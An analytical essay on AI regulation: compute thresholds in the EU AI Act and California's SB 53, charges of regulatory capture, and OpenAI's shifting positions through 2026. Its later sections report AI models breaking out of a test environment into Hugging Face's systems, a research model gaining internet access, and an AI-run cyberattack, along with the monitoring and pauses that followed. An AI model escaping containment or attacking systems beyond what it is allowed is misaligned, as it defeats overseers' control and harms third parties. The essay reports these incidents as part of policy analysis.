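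| Year | Cost of 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Developers who can pay | Cost of matching the 2023 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 million | 10 | $4 million |
| 2025 | $2 million | 20 | $220,000 |
| 2027 | $1 million | 40 | $12,000 |
| 2029 | $500,000 | 80 | $700 |

In these illustrative figures, a fixed limit on computing power covers eight times as many developers after six years, and a fixed limit on capability, which Altman preferred in principle, comes to cover hobbyists. Someone therefore has to keep raising either limit, and Tech Trenches argues that companies which fund the regulator would gain if the increases came late. Hassabis's plan does call for regular updates.

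Raising the threshold has a drawback for safety, though. If a model was dangerous in 2023, a $700 copy of it in 2029 is no safer unless defences have improved. Critics of regulatory capture and people worried about extinction want to move the threshold in opposite directions, and cheaper computing makes their disagreement worse.

### Thresholds that became law

Legislators have since set higher thresholds than Davidad's. The European Union did so in its AI Act, adopted in 2024, and California in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI.

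| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Whom it covers | Any company offering such a model in the EU, whether the model is open or closed | Developers of such models, with the heaviest duties on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
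| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework |

Ng worried most about making developers obtain a licence before training a model, and neither law does this. The European Commission can also raise its threshold as technology changes.

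California's revenue test directly addresses the complaint about small firms. A start-up that crosses 10<sup>26</sup> operations has some duties but needn't produce the full framework. But a rich laboratory with nothing on sale might train a very dangerous model and have fewer duties than a chatbot company. The EU has no such revenue test for its systemic-risk duties, and its compute threshold is ten times lower. On the assumptions above, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cost $10 million in 2027, which many start-ups could afford.

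Neither the European nor the Californian rules exempt the largest open models. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

### What researchers have found about capture

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, presented in 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for capture through 17 interviews with people close to US policy. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups in January and February of that year. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They counted industry influence as capture only if it produced a policy that went against the public interest. Under that definition, Mowshowitz could accept fewer competitors and still deny that capture had occurred.

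Most of the interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy. They mainly feared that industry pressure would lead to weak rules or none, the reverse of Ng's scenario. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those were doubtful. One said that developers weren't yet seeking regulatory moats because their products weren't yet commercially successful. Another said that barriers to entry mattered little compared with "billion-dollar training runs". A former congressional staffer did describe something close to the classic charge, in which large companies write their existing practices into law so that they spend nothing extra and competitors have to catch up.

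Seventeen interviews can't establish how often this happens, and there was very little AI regulation to capture in early 2024. The first doubter's reason is also weaker now, since AI companies have plenty of revenue to protect. Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of some capture accusations made by companies that stood to gain, and gave LeCun's among their examples. They included the Senate testimony of Altman, Marcus and Montgomery in the same list.

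*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were influence over public debate and the evasion or contested reading of existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the arguments that most often accompanied them.

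Ng made a similar argument against burdensome rules to the Senate, but he offered it as a defence against capture, while in this research it appears as a means of capture. The count measures what journalists report, so it can't show that companies never seek strict rules to exclude rivals. But both studies suggest that people who worry about industry influence should look at least as hard at lobbying for weak rules, and OpenAI's own record is relevant there.

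### The charge since 2025

LeCun renewed his accusation in November 2025, this time against Anthropic. The company had reported a cyberattack that AI carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy had responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun said companies like Anthropic were using dubious studies to frighten people into rules against open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar charge and repeated it in August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported.

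In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Ng (2026) also complained that Anthropic had limited how much its Claude Fable 5 model would help people building competing models, and that it had at first weakened the model's answers without telling them. He thought Anthropic was using safety arguments to hinder competitors. The case shows how a safety rule and a commercial advantage can coincide, though it isn't regulatory capture, because no regulator had asked for the restriction.

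The US government then restricted exports of the model on security grounds, and Anthropic had to switch it off for every user in the world. This is harder for Ng's side to explain, because a company that talks up the danger of its products may convince a regulator to restrict them.

In a letter in his newsletter The Batch, Ng accepted that AI's new ability to find software vulnerabilities was a legitimate risk and called a White House order on frontier models a reasonable compromise. He still feared overregulation, which he compared to rules in some American states that require hundreds of hours of training to braid hair for money. By August he was again accusing a "handful" of large laboratories of fear-mongering, according to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026). He said that companies that spend billions on a model don't like it when someone gives away a comparable one, and that regulation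 would impose a "high toll" on newcomers.

The dispute over open models has become rather rigid. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, complained that people said one bill was "killing open source" even after hearing that it put no restrictions on open models but expensive ones on the closed laboratories. He admitted that he hadn't read the bill yet.

By July 2026 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all published plans for outside testing of frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported critics' fears that such rules would entrench the biggest companies, which already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through certification, and make it much harder for start-ups and open-source developers to compete. The following month, according to Fortune, smaller laboratories objected that Washington had gone over its framework for testing frontier models with the leading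 companies but was keeping it private. This is probably the most worrying problem critics have pointed to since 2023, because it gives companies that have seen the test a chance to prepare that their smaller rivals lack.

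## The charge that OpenAI asked for rules that would not touch its own business

Kevin Drum, an American political blogger, read "Governance of superintelligence" the day after it came out and found almost no regulation in it. In *Should AI be regulated?*, on his blog Jabberwocking, he wrote that people generally put AGI ten or fifteen years away. OpenAI defined superintelligence as well beyond AGI, so Drum estimated that it was "the better part of 20 years" away. He said Altman proposed to regulate only superintelligence, leaving ChatGPT and the rest of OpenAI's profitable work "entirely unregulated". Drum thought Altman was presenting himself as reasonable while in practice advocating the Wild West.

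Drum was annoyed that Altman had sounded so keen on rules at the Senate a few days earlier. He didn't claim that Altman was wrong about policy, and he doubted that AI would ever move slowly enough, or that anyone could define it well enough, for regulation to work.

OpenAI had defended the exemption partly by likening the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies. It also wrote that "we must mitigate the risks of today's AI technology too", so "entirely unregulated" overstates its position. But it left those risks to "society's likely approaches" without naming any, and the United States had no federal law written for chatbots. The comparison with the internet is also less reassuring than OpenAI seems to have intended, since many people thought governments had handled social media badly.

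A better reply to Drum is that the post added to Altman's testimony rather than replacing it. Quartz reported the two together. The licences Altman described at the hearing did not depend on superintelligence, so they might have arrived much sooner than Drum expected, though someone who had read only the post couldn't have known this.

*OpenAI says AI should be regulated like nukes. Really?* (2023), a column on the site Creative Collaboration, was published on the same day as Drum's and was ruder. The columnist compared the post to "marketing pablum" and thought OpenAI was clearly talking up the threat to make readers want a responsible-looking company to reach superintelligence before a bad actor did. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit but was by then valued at $30 billion, and it hadn't been fully open about its language models since 2019.

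The columnist treated superintelligence as another name for AGI, although OpenAI had defined it as dramatically more capable than AGI. This mistake weakens the column's case, because rules that began at AGI would affect OpenAI's business years before rules that began far above it. Drum got the distinction right, which makes his version of the charge stronger.

### Present harms

Other critics objected to the subject of superintelligence itself. In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, wrote that the argument that AI could cause extinction depended on a "hypothetical and unproven" risk that AGI would soon arise from current language models.

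OpenAI argued that rules for chatbots would distract from superintelligence, and its critics argued the reverse. Neither side offered much evidence that worrying about one makes governments neglect the other. Commenters on Drum's post were more practical. One asked who would be liable if an AI libelled or discriminated against somebody. Another wanted developers to answer for the copyrighted work they had trained on. A third thought that a company serious about regulation would propose model legislation, and suggested offering OpenAI rules on privacy and attribution to see how it reacted. This is a good test, because such rules would have cost OpenAI money in 2023.

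The columnist was an odd ally for these critics. Fake pictures of a fire at the Pentagon had just briefly shaken the stock market, and in the column about OpenAI's exemption, the columnist blamed Twitter rather than image generators. Twitter had sold a verification badge to the account that spread the pictures, which the columnist thought anyone could have made in Photoshop. The columnist did agree that a flood of fake news and images was the main danger for the foreseeable future.

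OpenAI's vocabulary had changed quickly. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* counted only two occasions in eight years on which the company's official blog had used the word, both in 2023. Within three months, Altman had gone from treating superintelligence as a long-term matter to calling for work on its governance. He had been thinking about a world after AGI since before he helped start OpenAI, so the count mostly shows a change in what the company was willing to discuss in public, though that change could look like a marketing decision.

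Specialists in nuclear policy gave Drum's side another argument, perhaps unintentionally. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, wrote that AI and nuclear technology were too different for an agency like the IAEA to work at all well. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, thought the agency seemed a reasonable model only on the surface. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy and that inspectors cannot weigh as they would nuclear material. If the proposed authority could not work, OpenAI's most advanced projects would escape its oversight, as ChatGPT would.

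### Burdening rivals, or burdening nobody

Like Bryson, Ng and LeCun, Drum accused OpenAI of self-interest. But while they feared rules heavy enough to crush smaller competitors, he thought OpenAI wanted no regulation at all and expected its proposed rules to burden nobody for about twenty years. That same month, The Economist took the other critics' view in an article headlined *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape*.

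Commenters on Drum's post disagreed about why OpenAI had asked for regulation. One dismissed the request as marketing hype, and another replied that companies sometimes do want regulation of their competitors. A third was sure that OpenAI wanted licensing so that it could kill off open-source AI.

A rule that applies to no one can't keep a rival out, so the charges can't both be true of the same rule at the same time. They could be true at different times, if a distant threshold starts to bind only when rivals get near it. Until then, the charges imply different behaviour. If OpenAI wanted a barrier against competitors, it should have supported strict rules when a legislature came close to passing some, whereas if Drum was right, it should have praised rules for the far future and resisted near-term ones.

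### What OpenAI did when rules came close

Altman's remark that OpenAI might leave the European Union, which he took back within days, fits Drum's prediction, as does some of OpenAI's earlier lobbying. In June 2023 Perrigo, who had reported the remark, published documents in TIME showing that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that brings heavy obligations under the EU's AI Act. The version of the act that the European Parliament approved that June no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and gave their developers fewer obligations.

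This lobbying was self-interested, but it was consistent with the post, in which OpenAI asked for light treatment of existing models. OpenAI's opposition to a California bill, SB 1047, is harder to reconcile with the post. The bill dealt with catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train, and by most estimates GPT-4 fell below its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, but they would not have needed a licence. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author to oppose it, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Saunders and Kokotajlo, the two former employees, replied that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it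 once it was proposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Kwon's argument was reasonable in itself. Altman had asked for a national agency in 2023, and fifty different state laws would be a nuisance. But in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI plan, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state laws, which federal policy would override (known as pre-emption). Two months later Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about a European-style system in which the government approves AI in advance, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". He could say that the licences he proposed in 2023 were for far fewer models. But by then OpenAI had opposed a state law on the ground that Washington should act, and had asked Washington for a voluntary scheme.

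This record supports Drum's view much better than Ng's. SB 1047 would have put duties on Meta's largest open models, so if OpenAI wanted to burden open-source rivals, it passed up a chance to do so. Altman's fear may still have been sincere, since people can be frightened of a technology and dislike every actual bill about it. GZERO Media described him in 2023 as touring the world to call for regulation while lobbying for the kind he liked, and quoted Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who believed Altman was serious about averting disaster.

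### OpenAI's proposals in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", with ideas for a world with superintelligence, from public wealth funds to a shorter working week. As Goldman reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, replied that changes this large would not happen by themselves, and that on this reading the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He thought OpenAI should put its lobbying skills and the industry's political money behind such an agenda. Drum had made a similar complaint, though about rules that were too distant rather than too ambitious to happen. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said she had heard all of it at the Senate's AI forums in 2023 and 2024 and still had her handwritten notes.

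Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI was kinder. He thought the paper improved on OpenAI's vaguer earlier ones and liked its suggestions on audits and incident reports. But he pointed out that Leading the Future, a political fund whose biggest donor was Greg Brockman, had campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Calvin also accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine California's SB 53 and of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to go after critics, including Encode. He was a party to that dispute, so his account of it needs some caution. The campaign against Bores is the more damaging point, because Brockman, who had signed the 2023 post, was paying to defeat a legislator who had written roughly the kind of law OpenAI said it wanted.

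From May the company's proposals became more specific. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). The 2023 post hadn't mentioned China. On 3 June OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a stronger CAISI, the federal centre for testing AI, and for a federal framework built on the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although a year earlier the company had wanted relief from state laws. Also in June, more than 200 state legislators urged Congress to drop a proposed three-year ban on state AI laws, according to the Future of Life Institute's *What does global governance of AI look like?*

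Also in June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international body that could coordinate the leading developers, including by "slowing frontier development when needed". Semafor reported the proposal alongside news that OpenAI had filed to sell shares to the public. In July Altman presented the idea in the Financial Times, again citing the IAEA. His forum would set standards, analyse risks and give the technology to countries and companies that followed the rules. That access at least gives them a reason to join, which the 2023 post did not. However, SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) noted that outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre, and cited Brookings Institution analysts who wanted governments to accept the industry's help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

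In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. He wanted them to cover "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and exempt start-ups and researchers. OpenAI had drawn a similar line in 2023 that exempted its own products, but it was now asking for rules that would apply to itself. Lehane also wanted the law to make developers monitor for misaligned behaviour and promptly notify any other organisation whose systems a model broke into.

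Lehane also endorsed four California bills, and admitted that OpenAI had declined to support some of them before the recent jump in capabilities. One of them, SB 1119, would require independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use. This comes close to what Drum's commenters had asked for, a rule about present harm in a product people already use. Audits were also one of the burdens from which OpenAI had wanted to exempt weaker models in 2023. But OpenAI was under pressure by the time of the endorsement, because Florida had sued it in June for allegedly marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding its risks. The legislature had also already passed all four bills. Support at that stage can still influence a governor, but it helps a bill less than support in committee, when opponents are trying to weaken it.

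Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute and once advised the Federal Trade Commission, had a cynical explanation. In remarks that AI Now republished, she said the public had become so afraid of AI that technology executives could no longer oppose every rule, so their next best move was "to place yourself in the driver's seat". If she is right, OpenAI changed its position because the politics had changed, though Lehane attributed the shift to changes in the models. Both changes happened in the same months, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which was responsible. Kak's explanation also connects the two charges, since a company that can no longer avoid rules has a strong reason to help write them.

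On 30 November Altman and Brockman returned to the subject of their 2023 post, this time without Sutskever. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before each increase in capability, and the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two wanted AI laboratories to agree on this among themselves.

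The reception was about as sceptical as in 2023. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) compared the news to a headline in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and wished there were someone who could do something about it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment that shares its title with OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) called the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

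Downes is too dismissive. A limit that rises when a developer proves its safeguards could be quite strict, if someone else judges the proof. OpenAI also pointed to perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, as a possible measure of progress. Its 2023 proposal had lacked such a measure. But Downes has a point if the laboratories both set the limits and decide when they have earned the next one.

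### Pauses and safety cases

Landymore's joke was a little unfair, because OpenAI had slowed itself down more than once that year. In July its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also began to monitor far more of its training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that this took "a fifth of the machine". OpenAI's estimate was lower than that suggests, at about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, as Pachocki admitted,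 it had underestimated what the model could do.

In September OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, reports that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

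The same document introduces safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to run. Aviation and nuclear power regulators rely on them. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

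These measures took time and computing power from OpenAI in a close race, so they are better evidence of sincerity than any blog post. They also resemble the voluntary first step in the 2023 plan. But the August and late September pauses both followed containment failures, and each time OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the industry had settled on the blander word "pacing".

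### How far away superintelligence looks now

Drum, who called the whole idea "pie in the sky", estimated that superintelligence would arrive in the early 2040s. OpenAI forecast that within ten years, by May 2033, AI would outdo experts in most domains and produce as much as a huge corporation. Three and a half years in, AI has already proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Lehane wrote in September that AI agents could do some research tasks that take skilled people several days, though AI was not yet improving itself without human help. The forecast about experts looks cautious, if anything, and Drum's dismissal has aged badly. The forecast about output is hard to check because nobody has a good way to compare a model's output with a corporation's.

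Later events have given more support to his complaint about the exemption. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover security flaws that nobody knew about and work out attacks that use them, even against many systems with strong defences, and it needs no step-by-step human direction. Yet at the end of November, Altman and Brockman still described superintelligence as something in the future. If governments had adopted the 2023 plan and set its threshold at superintelligence, Astra would have been exempt.
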